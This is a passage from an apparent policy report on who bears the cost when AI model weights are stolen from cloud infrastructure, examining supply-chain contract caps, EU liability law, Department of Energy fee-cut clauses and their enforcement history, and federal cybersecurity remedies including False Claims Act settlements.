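The rule rests on the assumption that companies can protect themselves by contract. That is reasonable for a developer that could have asked its operator for better terms or paid for stronger security, but less convincing for Mercor's workers, who had no opportunity to negotiate with LiteLLM's maintainers.

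### Passing duties and costs along the chain

A developer can use a flow-down clause to influence companies with which it has no contract. The clause might require the operator to buy only from makers that promise to report flaws quickly, provide fixes for a set number of years and list the software components in their products. An operator that buys from any other maker is in breach. But the developer still needs a beneficiary clause or a direct agreement to sue a maker that promises fixes and then fails to provide them.

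Nvidia's licence also passes terms down the supply chain, but mainly to protect Nvidia. A customer that offers a product using the software must sign agreements with its end users that are "at least as protective" as the licence. Those agreements could include Nvidia's limits on liability, so a developer's cloud contract could protect a company the developer has never dealt with.

Indemnities can pass the cost of a claim back up the supply chain if each company promises to cover its customer for the same events. If CoreWeave had to indemnify OpenAI for an incident involving a flaw in Nvidia's software, it could not recover the money under Nvidia's published indemnity, which covers only claims that Nvidia's products infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets. CoreWeave would bear the cost itself unless it had negotiated better terms.

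The published licence also contains a broad indemnity in Nvidia's favour, which requires the customer to defend Nvidia against third-party claims arising from products or services that use the software. If a developer with no Nvidia contract sued Nvidia over a flaw on its operator's machines, Nvidia might be able to make the operator pay for the defence, even though the developer is the operator's own customer.

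Deadlines can also stop an operator from passing a claim on to its supplier. Nvidia's licence requires a customer to report a suspected breach of warranty within five business days of identifying it. An operator that waited for the developer's investigators to finish could miss that deadline. The operator could try to transfer its claim to the developer instead, but the licence forbids customers to transfer their rights without Nvidia's permission. An operator that wants to pass on a security claim therefore needs its purchase contracts to match its customer contracts on the definition of an incident, the deadlines and the exclusions.

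### How a claim shrinks

Caps reduce a claim at each step. Suppose that a flaw in another company's software leads to a theft under the invented contract, which costs the developer $5 billion. The operator's cap is $1 billion. It paid $200 million for the affected servers, which is the server maker's cap, and the server maker paid the software's author $5 million over the previous 12 months, which is the author's cap. If every company recovers as much as its contract allows, they divide the loss like this:

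| Company | Loses or pays | Recovers from the next company | Bears in the end | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | 80% |
| Cloud operator | $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million | 16% |
| Server maker | $200 million | $5 million | $195 million | 3.9% |
| Software author | $5 million | Nothing | $5 million | 0.1% |

The general rule is:

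amount that reaches a company = the smallest of the original loss and every cap up to and including that company's

A low cap in one contract therefore limits every claim further up the supply chain. If the operator had capped its liability at $3 million, the server maker and the author could not owe more than that for this theft, even if their own contracts allowed more.

The author made the mistake but bears a thousandth of the loss, and it would probably pay less than that. The server maker could argue that the operator's payment to the developer was a consequential loss, as the Sixth Circuit held the card companies' charges were in *Spec's*. If that argument succeeded, the server maker would owe nothing. Each claim might also fail for other reasons. If each of the three claims had a 60 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 22 per cent, and the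 author's expected payment would be about $1.1 million.

Software makers, like cloud operators, can defend low liability caps on the grounds that one flaw can affect many customers at once. Without caps, a software maker would have to charge every customer for that risk, including those with nothing worth stealing.

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud operators should have legal obligations to provide secure infrastructure. If developers could enforce such obligations, they could hold one company responsible, the one that chooses the equipment and often installs the updates. But an operator cannot easily find a hidden flaw in another company's chip, so it would have to pay for some thefts caused by mistakes it could not have prevented.

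### What two EU laws change

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. A court must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide a security update that the product needed to stay safe. The manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

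Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, however, so a developer cannot use it to recover the value of stolen weights. It covers death, injury, some property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. Under its preamble, purely economic losses and privacy violations do not create liability by themselves. If a thief only copied workers' personal data, the workers would therefore usually need another legal basis for a claim, such as data protection law.

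The directive could still help a business that has to compensate an injured person, because the business can seek a contribution from other companies liable for the same damage. A small software company can protect itself by getting the manufacturer that uses its component to waive this right. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the resulting defects.

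The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to keep insecure products from reaching buyers. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU will have to design products securely, check the components they take from others, and provide security updates for at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. They must also inform affected users, which could give a cloud operator time to shut down vulnerable machines.

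Regulators can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's main duties. The buyer receives none of that money, and the Act doesn't give business customers a right to damages. An operator can partly make up for this by making compliance with the Act a term of its purchase contract. A manufacturer that stopped providing updates too early would then also be in breach of contract, though the contract's exclusions and caps on liability would still apply.

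The Act also leaves out most cloud services, which the EU regulates mainly through its NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity. It covers only products on the EU market. An operator that bought servers for a data centre in Texas would have no right to updates under the Act, though it might receive them anyway if the manufacturer used the same firmware everywhere.

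## How does the US Department of Energy scale fee cuts to the severity of a breach?

Since 2004, the US Department of Energy has had contract clauses that tie a contractor's pay to the severity of a breach. The visible cloud contracts have no such clauses. The department owns the laboratories and factories that design and build the country's nuclear weapons, and it hires companies and universities to run them. It reimburses these contractors' costs and pays a fee on top, which is their profit. Cutting the fee therefore reduces profit without reducing the budget for guards, locks and computers.

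### What Congress required

In October 1999, Congress added section 234B to the Atomic Energy Act, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. The section creates two sanctions for breaking the Department of Energy's rules on protecting classified or sensitive information. One is a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, before any adjustment for inflation. The other is a cut in what the department pays the contractor. The department's contracts must provide for these cuts and "specify various degrees of violations" and the reduction for each. Congress let the department define the degrees and choose the amounts.

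The department proposed its clauses in 2001 and issued them in December 2003. Some critics thought the proposed cuts were out of proportion to the contractor's fault, according to the department's explanation in the Federal Register (2003), the government's official journal. In response, the department lowered the maximum cut from 50 to 25 per cent for a second-degree failure and from 25 to 10 per cent for a third-degree failure. It also required officials to consider mitigating factors, which the proposal had made optional.

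Other critics said that phrases such as "reasonably expected to result in" damage were too vague, and that nobody should lose money merely for creating a risk, since some risk is always present. The department kept the wording, replying that the terms already appeared in its directives and in presidential orders, and that a contractor could lose fee only if it failed to comply with its contract.

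According to the Department of Energy's *904.402 General*, two of the early clauses applied to most contractors with access to classified information. Clause 952.204-76 covered only classified information, while 952.223-76 also covered worker safety. Clause 952.242-71 replaced them and covers security, safety and the environment. The department reissued it in June 2026 in *Part 942* of its acquisition rules, with the same degrees and percentages as in the Department of Energy's *952.242-71 Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024).

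### The three degrees

The clause sorts security failures by the damage they caused or could reasonably be expected to cause. The table's last column applies the percentages to a contractor that has earned a $50 million fee for half a year.

| Degree | Damage caused or reasonably expected | Main type of information at risk | Share of the period's fee | Cut on a $50 million fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
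| First | Exceptionally grave damage to national security | Top Secret information, intelligence under special controls, high-risk nuclear weapons data | 26 to 100% | $13 million to $50 million |
| Second | Serious damage to national security | Secret information | 11 to 26% | $5.5 million to $13 million |
| Third | Undue risk to the common defence and security | Confidential information | Up to 11% | Up to $5.5 million |

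The department measures the severity of a breach mainly by the classification level of the information involved. Officials classify information according to the harm its disclosure could do, so the contractor knows before any breach roughly how much fee each kind of loss puts at risk. The department does not have to prove what the lost information was worth. A developer suing over stolen weights cannot avoid that proof in the same way, because no official scale ranks its secrets.

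But classification is a coarse measure of severity. Losing one Top Secret page and losing a whole archive are both first-degree failures. The department can treat them differently because the range of fee cuts for the first degree is wide, but that range also leaves the contractor unsure whether it would lose a quarter of its fee or all of it.

The department can cut the fee even if nobody can show that information leaked. A contractor that broke the rules by leaving Secret files on an open network would have committed a second-degree failure, because it created a risk of disclosure. A similar rule would help a developer that could not prove an intruder had copied its checkpoints. The department can cut the fee only if the contractor broke a requirement, so a contractor that took every required precaution would not lose any fee just because an attacker defeated them.

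Late reporting is a separate failure. It is a first-degree failure if a contractor does not promptly report a loss of Top Secret information, and a second-degree failure for any other classified information. The fee cut for failing to report a loss can therefore be larger than the cut for the loss itself. On the $50 million fee, a contractor that lost a Confidential document would risk up to $5.5 million. If it then failed to report the loss, it would risk a further $5.5 million to $13 million.

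The clause also grades failures to correct weaknesses. A contractor that loses Top Secret or Secret information and is slow to fix the cause commits another failure of the same degree as the loss. Failing to deal with a known vulnerability in time is a third-degree failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Several minor lapses can also count as a third-degree failure if together they show that the contractor's security management is deteriorating. The department can therefore act on warning signs, whereas a claim for damages requires a loss.

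### How the department sets the amount

The contracting officer, who administers the contract for the government, decides the degree of the failure and the percentage of the cut without needing the contractor's agreement. A more senior official, the head of the contracting activity, must approve any cut. That official must also approve any decision not to cut the fee for a failure that would otherwise justify it, so an officer who works closely with a contractor cannot waive a cut alone.

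Four of the mitigating factors apply to security failures:

- how much control the contractor had over the event
- what it had done beforehand to anticipate and prevent such an event
- whether it found the problem itself, and how well it responded
- its general security record, including whether that record was improving

The list is not exhaustive. The first factor can protect a contractor that inherited a problem, such as documents its predecessor misclassified. The third rewards a contractor for looking for its own mistakes, which the department may otherwise never hear about.

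It is less clear whether mitigating factors can reduce a cut below the minimum for its degree. The Department of Energy's *Subpart 942.71—Conditional Payment of Fee, Profit, and Other Incentives* (2024) allowed a cut "below the applicable range". The June 2026 version omits that phrase, although the clause still allows mitigating factors to reduce the cut. A contractor with strong mitigation for a first-degree failure could argue for a cut of less than 26 per cent, but the department could reply that 26 per cent is the clause's minimum.

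The contracting officer divides the total fee available under the contract into equal periods of either six or twelve months. Choosing twelve months can double the amount a contractor could lose. A contractor that earns $100 million a year in fees would risk $13 million to $50 million for a first-degree failure under six-month periods, and $26 million to $100 million under twelve-month periods.

The percentages apply to the fee the contractor would otherwise have earned, rather than to the most it could have earned. If poor work had already reduced the $50 million to $30 million, the minimum first-degree cut would fall from $13 million to $7.8 million. Contractors performing badly in other ways therefore stand to lose less of their fee from a security failure.

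Each failure can lead to its own cut. If the contractor lost 20 per cent for a second-degree failure and 5 per cent for each of two third-degree failures, it would lose 30 per cent in total, or $15 million. Total cuts for a period, including those under other clauses, cannot exceed the fee earned in that period. The clause therefore never requires the contractor to pay for damage out of its other funds, however grave the breach.

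The department normally cuts the fee soon after the period ends, but if it learns of the failure later, it can make the cut then. A contractor that has already received more than it is due must return the excess immediately. First Data had no comparable right when it withheld card payments from Spec's.

A contractor can challenge a cut under the Contract Disputes Act. But the contract gives the contracting officer sole discretion, so the contractor has to show that the decision was arbitrary or capricious, which is harder than showing that a smaller cut would have been fairer.

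Contractors can still win disputes over fees. In 2018 a judge upheld his ruling that the government must return more than $20 million it had taken back from the company building a nuclear fuel plant in South Carolina (Leone, 2018, *Judge Stands by $20M Fee Ruling for Contractor in MFFF Lawsuit*). That case may not have involved the severity clause, but it shows that courts review the government's decisions to reclaim fees.

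### The separate clause for laboratory operators

Contractors that manage and operate the department's laboratories and weapons plants have their own clause, 970.5215-3. The Department of Energy's *970.0404-2 General* identifies it as the clause that implements section 234B for those contracts. The clause also scales fee cuts to three degrees of failure. The *FFDG Prime Contract* for Fermilab, a contractor-run particle physics laboratory in Illinois, ties the cuts to the periods over which the department evaluates the contractor's work.

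These operators usually have much of their fee at risk already. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Its *Performance Evaluation Plan* (2007) for Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, set a maximum fee of $73.28 million for the 2008 fiscal year and made 70 per cent of it depend on performance. NNSA can therefore penalise weak security twice, by awarding less of the performance fee and then using the severity clause to cut what remains.

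### Fee cuts in practice

The clearest examples of the clause in use concern safety. In February 2014 a truck caught fire at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground nuclear waste store in New Mexico, and radioactive material escaped in a separate accident that month. The department classed the fire as a second-degree failure by the contractor, Nuclear Waste Partnership, and imposed the maximum cut of 25 per cent, or about $2 million. A special board made the decision, and the contractor could earn back half the money by correcting the problems, according to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication.

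The department made a second cut, of 50 per cent, under the same clause. The contractor earned $561,266 of a possible $8.2 million that year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP Contractor NWP Earns Only 7 Percent of FY’14 Available Fee*. The two cuts cannot explain the whole loss, since together they would have left the contractor at least a quarter of its fee. It also missed performance targets because the site was closed, and the department's *FY14 NWP Fee Scorecards* show that it earned nothing for several targets.

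The radioactive release came from a drum that Los Alamos had packed. The department found a first-degree failure by the laboratory's operator, Los Alamos National Security (LANS), and paid it $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). NNSA justified the finding by citing damage and clean-up costs of more than $2.5 million, as quoted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group. NNSA also withdrew a contract extension that LANS had already earned. In the same year's evaluation, NNSA (2014) noted that LANS had done well in some areas of security, so the case shows how large a first-degree cut can be but not how the department would punish a leak of information.

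On 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which stores bomb-grade uranium. They spray-painted slogans on the uranium store and splashed it with human blood. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report for Babcock and Wilcox Y-12 Technical Services, LLC* described a "complete failure" of the security system and the guards' response. The contractor, B&W Y-12, had loosened security requirements and left a perimeter camera out of service. It had also not classed such cameras as critical equipment, although the department required it to.

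NNSA concluded that the intrusion alone would have cost the contractor its entire fee for operations. It then raised the rating to "satisfactory" because B&W Y-12 had replaced its security managers, repaired equipment and sharply reduced false alarms within two months, and because its other operational work was acceptable. The contractor's response therefore had a large effect on its pay, much as the third mitigating factor in the severity clause is meant to work.

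The breach still cost B&W Y-12 $12.2 million (Huotari, 2013, *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million*). The company lost all of its security-related fee, and NNSA took another $10 million after the event through a discretionary "negative overall management fee adjustment". The security-related fee was therefore apparently only about $2.2 million, or less than 4 per cent of the $60.9 million available.

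B&W Y-12 earned $35.9 million that year and missed out on $25 million, about half of it because of the breach. Its work on a planned uranium building also received an "unsatisfactory" rating, after designers found that the equipment would not fit inside. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Releases FY 2012 Performance Reviews; Y-12 Marked Down for UPF, Security* (2014) called the year the company's worst in its 12 at the site.

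NNSA does not appear to have used the severity clause at Y-12. It had reserved the power to do so in that year's fee plan, but in its evaluation it explained the result in terms of performance ratings. The present clause would also fit the intrusion poorly, because its degrees of severity for security breaches concern classified information, and the main danger at Y-12 was to uranium.

The department has also cut fees after a failed test. The operator of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California received $37.7 million of a possible $53.7 million for the 2008 fiscal year, partly because it performed badly in a security exercise that April. The published figures do not show how much of the $16 million reduction was for the exercise. POGO, a watchdog group, described the cut in *Livermore Lab Has to Pay for Safety and Security Problems* and asked whether it was large enough. Reducing fees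 after a failed test lets a customer respond to poor security before an attacker exploits it.

### Civil penalties under part 824

The department's second sanction under section 234B is a fine, which it imposes under 10 CFR part 824. A fine does not depend on how much fee the contractor earned. The department can also fine a subcontractor, which a fee cut cannot directly reach because it works only through a contract with the department. For certain non-profit operators, however, a year's fines cannot exceed the fees the department paid them that year.

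The most prominent example began in October 2006, when police searched the home of a woman who worked for a Los Alamos subcontractor and found classified documents and a USB drive. She had a security clearance and had taken the material from a highly classified part of the laboratory, according to *Los Alamos National Laboratory* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

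LANS had taken over the laboratory from the University of California a few months earlier, in June 2006. In July 2007 the department proposed to fine the university $3 million and LANS $300,000. According to Government Technology, the department blamed management failings at both, and the university's fine was the largest it had ever proposed for such violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Big nuclear fine proposed for UC* reported that the university's earlier management failings were part of the reason.

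Unlike a fee cut, a fine under part 824 begins with a preliminary notice, and the contractor can reply before the department decides. NNSA (2007) listed five violations in its preliminary notice to the university. At $100,000 each, they would come to only $500,000, so the department presumably reached its $3 million fine by counting each day of a continuing violation separately. After considering the university's reply, the department kept the fine at that amount in NNSA's *Final Notice of Violation* (2007) and gave the university 30 days to accept the decision or request a hearing.

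The university challenged the fine in court but settled that December. It agreed to pay $2.8 million, accept responsibility and drop the challenge, according to NNSA's announcement of the settlement (2007). The Daily Nexus, a student newspaper, reported that the university planned to pay out of its revenue from managing the laboratory, which is much the same source a fee cut would have drawn on. But the department had no current fee to reduce, because the university had already stopped running Los Alamos when the police found the documents.

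These fines were small compared with the fees at stake. The $300,000 proposed for LANS was about 0.4 per cent of the most it could earn in the 2008 fiscal year. If it had earned that full fee, even a third-degree cut at the 10 per cent maximum adopted in 2003 would have cost it $7.3 million. Congress let the department impose either a fee cut or a fine for a violation of its worker-safety rules, but not both. Section 234B contains no such restriction for security, so a serious leak could lead to both. The government also has wider powers, such as fraud claims under the False Claims Act and debarment from future contracts.

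### Have the cuts improved security?

The number of reported security incidents at Los Alamos fell from 18 in 2005 to 4 in 2007, according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security* (2008). The fines cannot explain much of the fall, because the department proposed them only in July 2007. A new operator also took over during that period. The 2006 removal of documents was the latest in almost a decade of serious incidents, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). Fee-cut rules had existed for nearly three years when the removal came to light.

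Counts of reported incidents are also ambiguous, because they fall both when security improves and when people stop reporting problems. A contractor whose profit depends on a clean record has a reason to stay silent. The clause is meant to counter this by penalizing late reporting and giving credit for self-reporting, but neither rule can affect whether a contractor reports a loss it expects nobody else to discover.

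Later events at Los Alamos were mixed. LANS earned 87.9 per cent of its available fee in the 2008 fiscal year, up from 81.3 per cent the year before, according to NNSA. In February 2009 NNSA officials warned that inaccurate plutonium inventories raised doubts about the laboratory's ability to "deter and detect theft", according to Government Executive's *Memo questions Los Alamos lab's control of plutonium* (2009). The alarm that prompted the warning involved no suspected theft. NNSA's *Final Notice of Violation* (2015) imposed another fine on LANS for mishandling classified information, though NNSA changed the amount after reading the company's reply.

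Y-12 provides the best evidence that a contractor can improve quickly when its fee is at risk. B&W Y-12 made most of its repairs before the fiscal year ended on 30 September, and the repairs raised its rating. But its team was also competing for the next contract to run the plant, which it lost. *Security breach given 'due consideration' in Y-12, Pantex award* (Huotari, 2013) reports that officials considered the intrusion in that competition, but that it did not decide the outcome. The prospect of losing the whole contract may have done more than the $12.2 million to speed up the repairs. The site would also have faced pressure to improve without a fee system, because three protesters had just reached its uranium store.

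The same case shows that a fee system depends on good inspections. Several government reviews earlier that year had found Y-12's security program "highly effective". Other assessments had identified weaknesses in how the contractor set and checked its own security requirements, but nobody fixed them before the breach. The threat of a fee cut gives a contractor little reason to correct a weakness that officials do not recognise until after a breach.

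The effect of the severity clause would be hard to isolate. The law requires the clause wherever a contractor might have access to classified information, so there is no similar group of contractors without it to compare with. The department could compare contractors with high and low fees, or sites before and after a fee cut, but managers, budgets and inspections often change at the same time.

The department reimburses contractors for the cost of complying with its security rules, so they rarely have to choose between a safeguard and their own profit. This makes even a modest fee cut more likely to work. According to GAO's *Security at DOE National Laboratories*, Los Alamos budgeted nearly $200 million for security in the 2007 fiscal year. That was far more than its operator, LANS, could earn in fees. If LANS had paid for that security itself, it could have saved more by neglecting it than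 it would have lost in a 100 per cent fee cut.

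## What other remedies does a government buyer have that a private buyer lacks?

The Department of Energy's severity clause is unusual even within the US government. Most agencies respond to a supplier's security failure with more general powers. A private buyer could negotiate some of these, but others come from statutes and can affect a supplier's business with every federal agency. The main rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government began rewriting in 2025, so many clauses now have new numbers.

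### Withholding payment and ending the contract

An agency that decides a contractor owes it money can usually deduct the sum from the next payment. Its contracting officer normally has to establish the debt in a written decision, which the contractor can challenge. In *United States v. Munsey Trust Co.* (1947), the Supreme Court held that the government has the same right of set-off as any other creditor. Federal debt-collection law goes further by letting one agency recover a debt from money that another agency owes the contractor. OpenAI and Meta, which are private buyers, gave up set-off in their agreements with CoreWeave.

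An agency can also hold back payment for work that falls short of the contract. In June 2022 the Defense Department advised its contracting officers that a contractor might be in material breach if it had no plan for meeting the required security standard or had made no progress on its plan. The department said they could respond by withholding progress payments, declining to extend the contract, or terminating all or part of it.

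Under the FAR, an agency can terminate a contract for default if the contractor delivers late, or if it breaks another important term and does not fix the problem after a written warning, usually within ten days. The agency can then buy the missing goods or services elsewhere and charge the contractor the extra cost. Meta gave up its claim to that cost in its agreement with CoreWeave. An agency also risks less than a private buyer if it misjudges the facts, because courts normally treat an unjustified default termination as a termination for convenience, which limits what the agency owes.

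An agency can terminate a contract for convenience even if the contractor is not at fault. The agency pays for completed work, a reasonable profit on that work and the cost of winding up, but not the profit the contractor expected on the rest. Courts intervene only if the agency acted in bad faith or clearly abused its discretion. In *G. L. Christian and Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims read this right into a contract that had omitted it.

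If the invented contract had five years left, an agency that terminated it for convenience would not owe the operator any of the $500 million profit the operator expected over those years. A private developer that had promised to pay for the machines whether or not it used them would still owe $5 billion in fees. Private companies can agree to easier termination terms, as Anthropic did with xAI, but a supplier that has borrowed money to build a data centre has good reason to refuse them.

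### Poor ratings and exclusion from future work

Under the FAR, agencies rate contractors' work on most larger contracts and share the ratings in a database that officials consult before awarding new contracts. A security lapse can lower a rating even if it caused no measurable loss. The contractor can comment on the rating, ask a more senior official to review it, and go to court if it thinks the rating is arbitrary. A poor rating matters most when other suppliers are competing for the next contract.

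Debarment is more severe because it bars a company from new contracts with any federal agency, usually for up to three years. The grounds include fraud, wilful failure to perform a contract, a history of poor performance, and knowingly failing to disclose certain crimes or false claims. An agency can also suspend a company while an investigation or court case continues. Both measures are meant to protect the government rather than punish the company, so it can often avoid debarment by replacing the managers responsible and fixing its controls.

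Debarment does not automatically end existing contracts or stop private customers from buying, so a debarred cloud operator could keep hosting a developer's model weights. But AWS and Microsoft sell to many federal agencies, so even a small chance of debarment could influence them more than the service credits they would owe a private customer.

The government can also exclude a supplier even if no breach has occurred. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the Homeland Security and Defense secretaries and the Director of National Intelligence can order agencies to stop buying from a supplier or to remove its products if there is a risk that someone could use them to spy, steal data or disrupt systems. An order can also stop contractors from using those products in their federal work. The supplier normally has 30 days to respond before an order is issued, and can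 later ask a federal appeals court to review it. The government published its first order in September 2025, against Acronis AG, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software.

The Defense Department has a separate power to exclude suppliers from its most sensitive systems. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over limits on military use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The dispute was not about a security breach, so an agency may try to use such a power for other reasons too.

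### The Defense Department's incident-reporting clause

The Defense Department adds its own clauses to the FAR in a supplement called DFARS. Clause 252.204-7012 covers sensitive but unclassified military information, such as engineering drawings. The department kept the clause's number and duties when it reorganised its rules, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

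A contractor under this clause must protect the information according to NIST SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology standard with 110 security requirements. It must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, even if it cannot show that any data left its systems. It must also preserve images of affected systems for at least 90 days, submit any malicious software it isolates, and give the department access for forensic analysis. Subcontractors that handle the information have the same duties.

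These duties resemble CoreWeave's promises to OpenAI, but the government's deadline and preservation period are public and apply throughout the supply chain. Under both, reporting an incident is not by itself an admission of poor security. The defence clause has no scale of fines or fee cuts, so the department relies on its general powers when a contractor breaches the clause.

The clause protects the government's information, so it is of limited use to an AI developer. Weights trained on controlled military data under a defence contract might count as military information, but weights that a developer trains for commercial sale normally would not, even if a defence agency buys access to the finished model.

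### Authorising cloud services through FedRAMP

A defence contractor remains responsible for covered information that it stores with an outside cloud company. It must ensure that the cloud service meets security requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. The contractor must also ensure that the service follows the defence department's rules on incident reporting, malware, evidence and forensic analysis, as Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) explains.

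FedRAMP reviews the security of cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to do a full review itself. Congress wrote it into law in 2022. In the traditional process, the provider documents its safeguards, an independent assessor tests them, and the provider keeps reporting weaknesses after authorisation. The required safeguards increase with the harm a failure could cause, and Moderate is the middle of three levels.

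If a provider stops meeting FedRAMP requirements, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation without proving a loss. This can cut the service off from much of the federal market. A private developer can require FedRAMP authorisation in its contract, but it has to check which service the authorisation covers. A cloud company may have authorisation for its government data centres but not for the machines it rents to the developer.

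### The certification programme in late 2026

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Defense Department's system for checking whether contractors meet its security standards. Level 1 covers basic safeguards, Level 2 covers NIST SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds protection against more capable attackers. In Phase 1, which began in November 2025, most contractors assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, Phase 2 would have required many Level 2 contractors to hire an outside assessor.

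The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July. The Department of War (the department's newer name) said in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that the programme had created "prohibitive compliance costs". It kept the self-assessments and planned a few assessments by government staff. According to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026), the department ordered contracting officers on 3 September to remove third-party assessments from contracts, and this order will take longer to reverse than the suspension.

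A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in place in mid-November. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the head of a five-person company said that preparing for a Level 2 assessment, paying the assessor and making any repairs would cost just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per person, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Witnesses also complained that the department often fails to mark clearly which information needs protection, so small firms secure far more than necessary.

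Companies can still require outside assessments in their own contracts. Redspin, a cybersecurity company that assesses contractors for CMMC, surveyed defence firms in the summer of 2026. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, while 39.5 per cent were undecided. Redspin benefits from demand for certification, but the survey suggests that a private buyer can keep a check that the government has paused.

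The suspension makes the department rely more on what contractors report about themselves, but a false report can leave them owing large sums under the False Claims Act.

### How the False Claims Act works

The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the US government, or causes someone else to do so. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government does not have to prove intent to defraud. A contractor that delivered everything on its invoice may still have made a false claim if it hid its failure to meet an important security requirement.

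A court can order the contractor to pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 (as of 2025). The court can impose the penalties even if the government lost nothing. A liability cap in the contract does not limit the damages or the penalties, because the liability comes from the statute.

A supplier is liable for the false claim itself, even if no security breach occurred. The government can argue that it paid for secure work and received insecure work. A private buyer can make a similar argument for ordinary damages, but it would recover the difference in value only once.

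Tripling the damages can change a supplier's incentives. Suppose the operator in the invented contract charged $30 million for the safeguard and never installed it. If a private customer found out and recovered the $30 million, the operator would be no worse off than if it had installed the safeguard, and if nobody found out, it would keep the money. If it instead had to pay a government customer $90 million when caught, cheating would lose money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeded one in three.

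The Act also makes detection more likely by rewarding insiders. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and normally receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government joins the case, or 25 to 30 per cent if it does not. An engineer who knows that a safeguard is missing could earn a large sum by reporting it. No comparable law helps a developer learn what its cloud operator's staff know, though the developer could offer its own rewards.

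### Cybersecurity settlements in 2025 and 2026

LOGZONE, a defence contractor in Alabama, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 over two Navy contracts. It had reported its own security score as a perfect 110, according to National Law Review's *A Growing Trend* (2026). Government assessors gave it −170 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The department alleged that LOGZONE had billed the Navy while knowingly leaving out required safeguards from May 2021 to March 2025. The department did not mention any theft of data in its announcement.

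Honeywell Aerospace agreed in August 2026 to pay about $2.04 million to settle a whistleblower's case. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) alleges that Honeywell knowingly submitted false claims between April 2020 and December 2023 while two of its networks did not meet NIST SP 800-171. About $973,000 was restitution, so Honeywell paid 2.1 times that amount rather than three times. The whistleblower received 18.4 per cent of the settlement, or about $376,000, almost four and a half years after filing the case. Honeywell also agreed not to charge the government for the settlement or its legal costs through other contracts.

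In November 2026, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million in the largest cybersecurity settlement under the False Claims Act so far. The companies allegedly billed the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA while knowing they lacked required safeguards and security plans. Consultants had told ILC that dozens of safeguards were missing, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). The whistleblower, ILC's former director of security, will receive $2.35 million.

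ILC also allegedly stored defence information with a cloud company without ensuring that the company met the FedRAMP Moderate requirements. For example, the whistleblower alleged that ILC used ordinary Office 365 for email instead of the version for government contractors. The government did not identify a specific cyberattack or data breach in its case, as Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes.

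In May 2025 Raytheon, its parent RTX and a company called Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million. The Department of Justice alleged in *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* that Raytheon had broken the Act by failing to meet the security requirements of its defence contracts and subcontracts. Nightwing had bought the business involved after the alleged failures. A company that acquires a cloud operator or chip maker could likewise have to pay for false claims made before the acquisition.

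A hardware maker can also face a claim over its product's security. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had falsely certified compliance with cybersecurity standards. A whistleblower brought the case even though there had been no data breach, according to Mondaq's *False Claims Act Enforcement*. A server maker that lied about the firmware in machines it sold to a federal agency could face similar allegations, even if its warranty promised little more than repair.

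These settlements do not prove that the companies broke the law, because no court decided the allegations. They are also small compared with the possible cost of stolen model weights. The Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements in the 2025 fiscal year, under 1 per cent of the $6.8 billion it recovered under the Act. Settlement amounts depend mainly on what the government paid under the affected contracts, so a supplier with a small contract could expose very valuable information and owe little.

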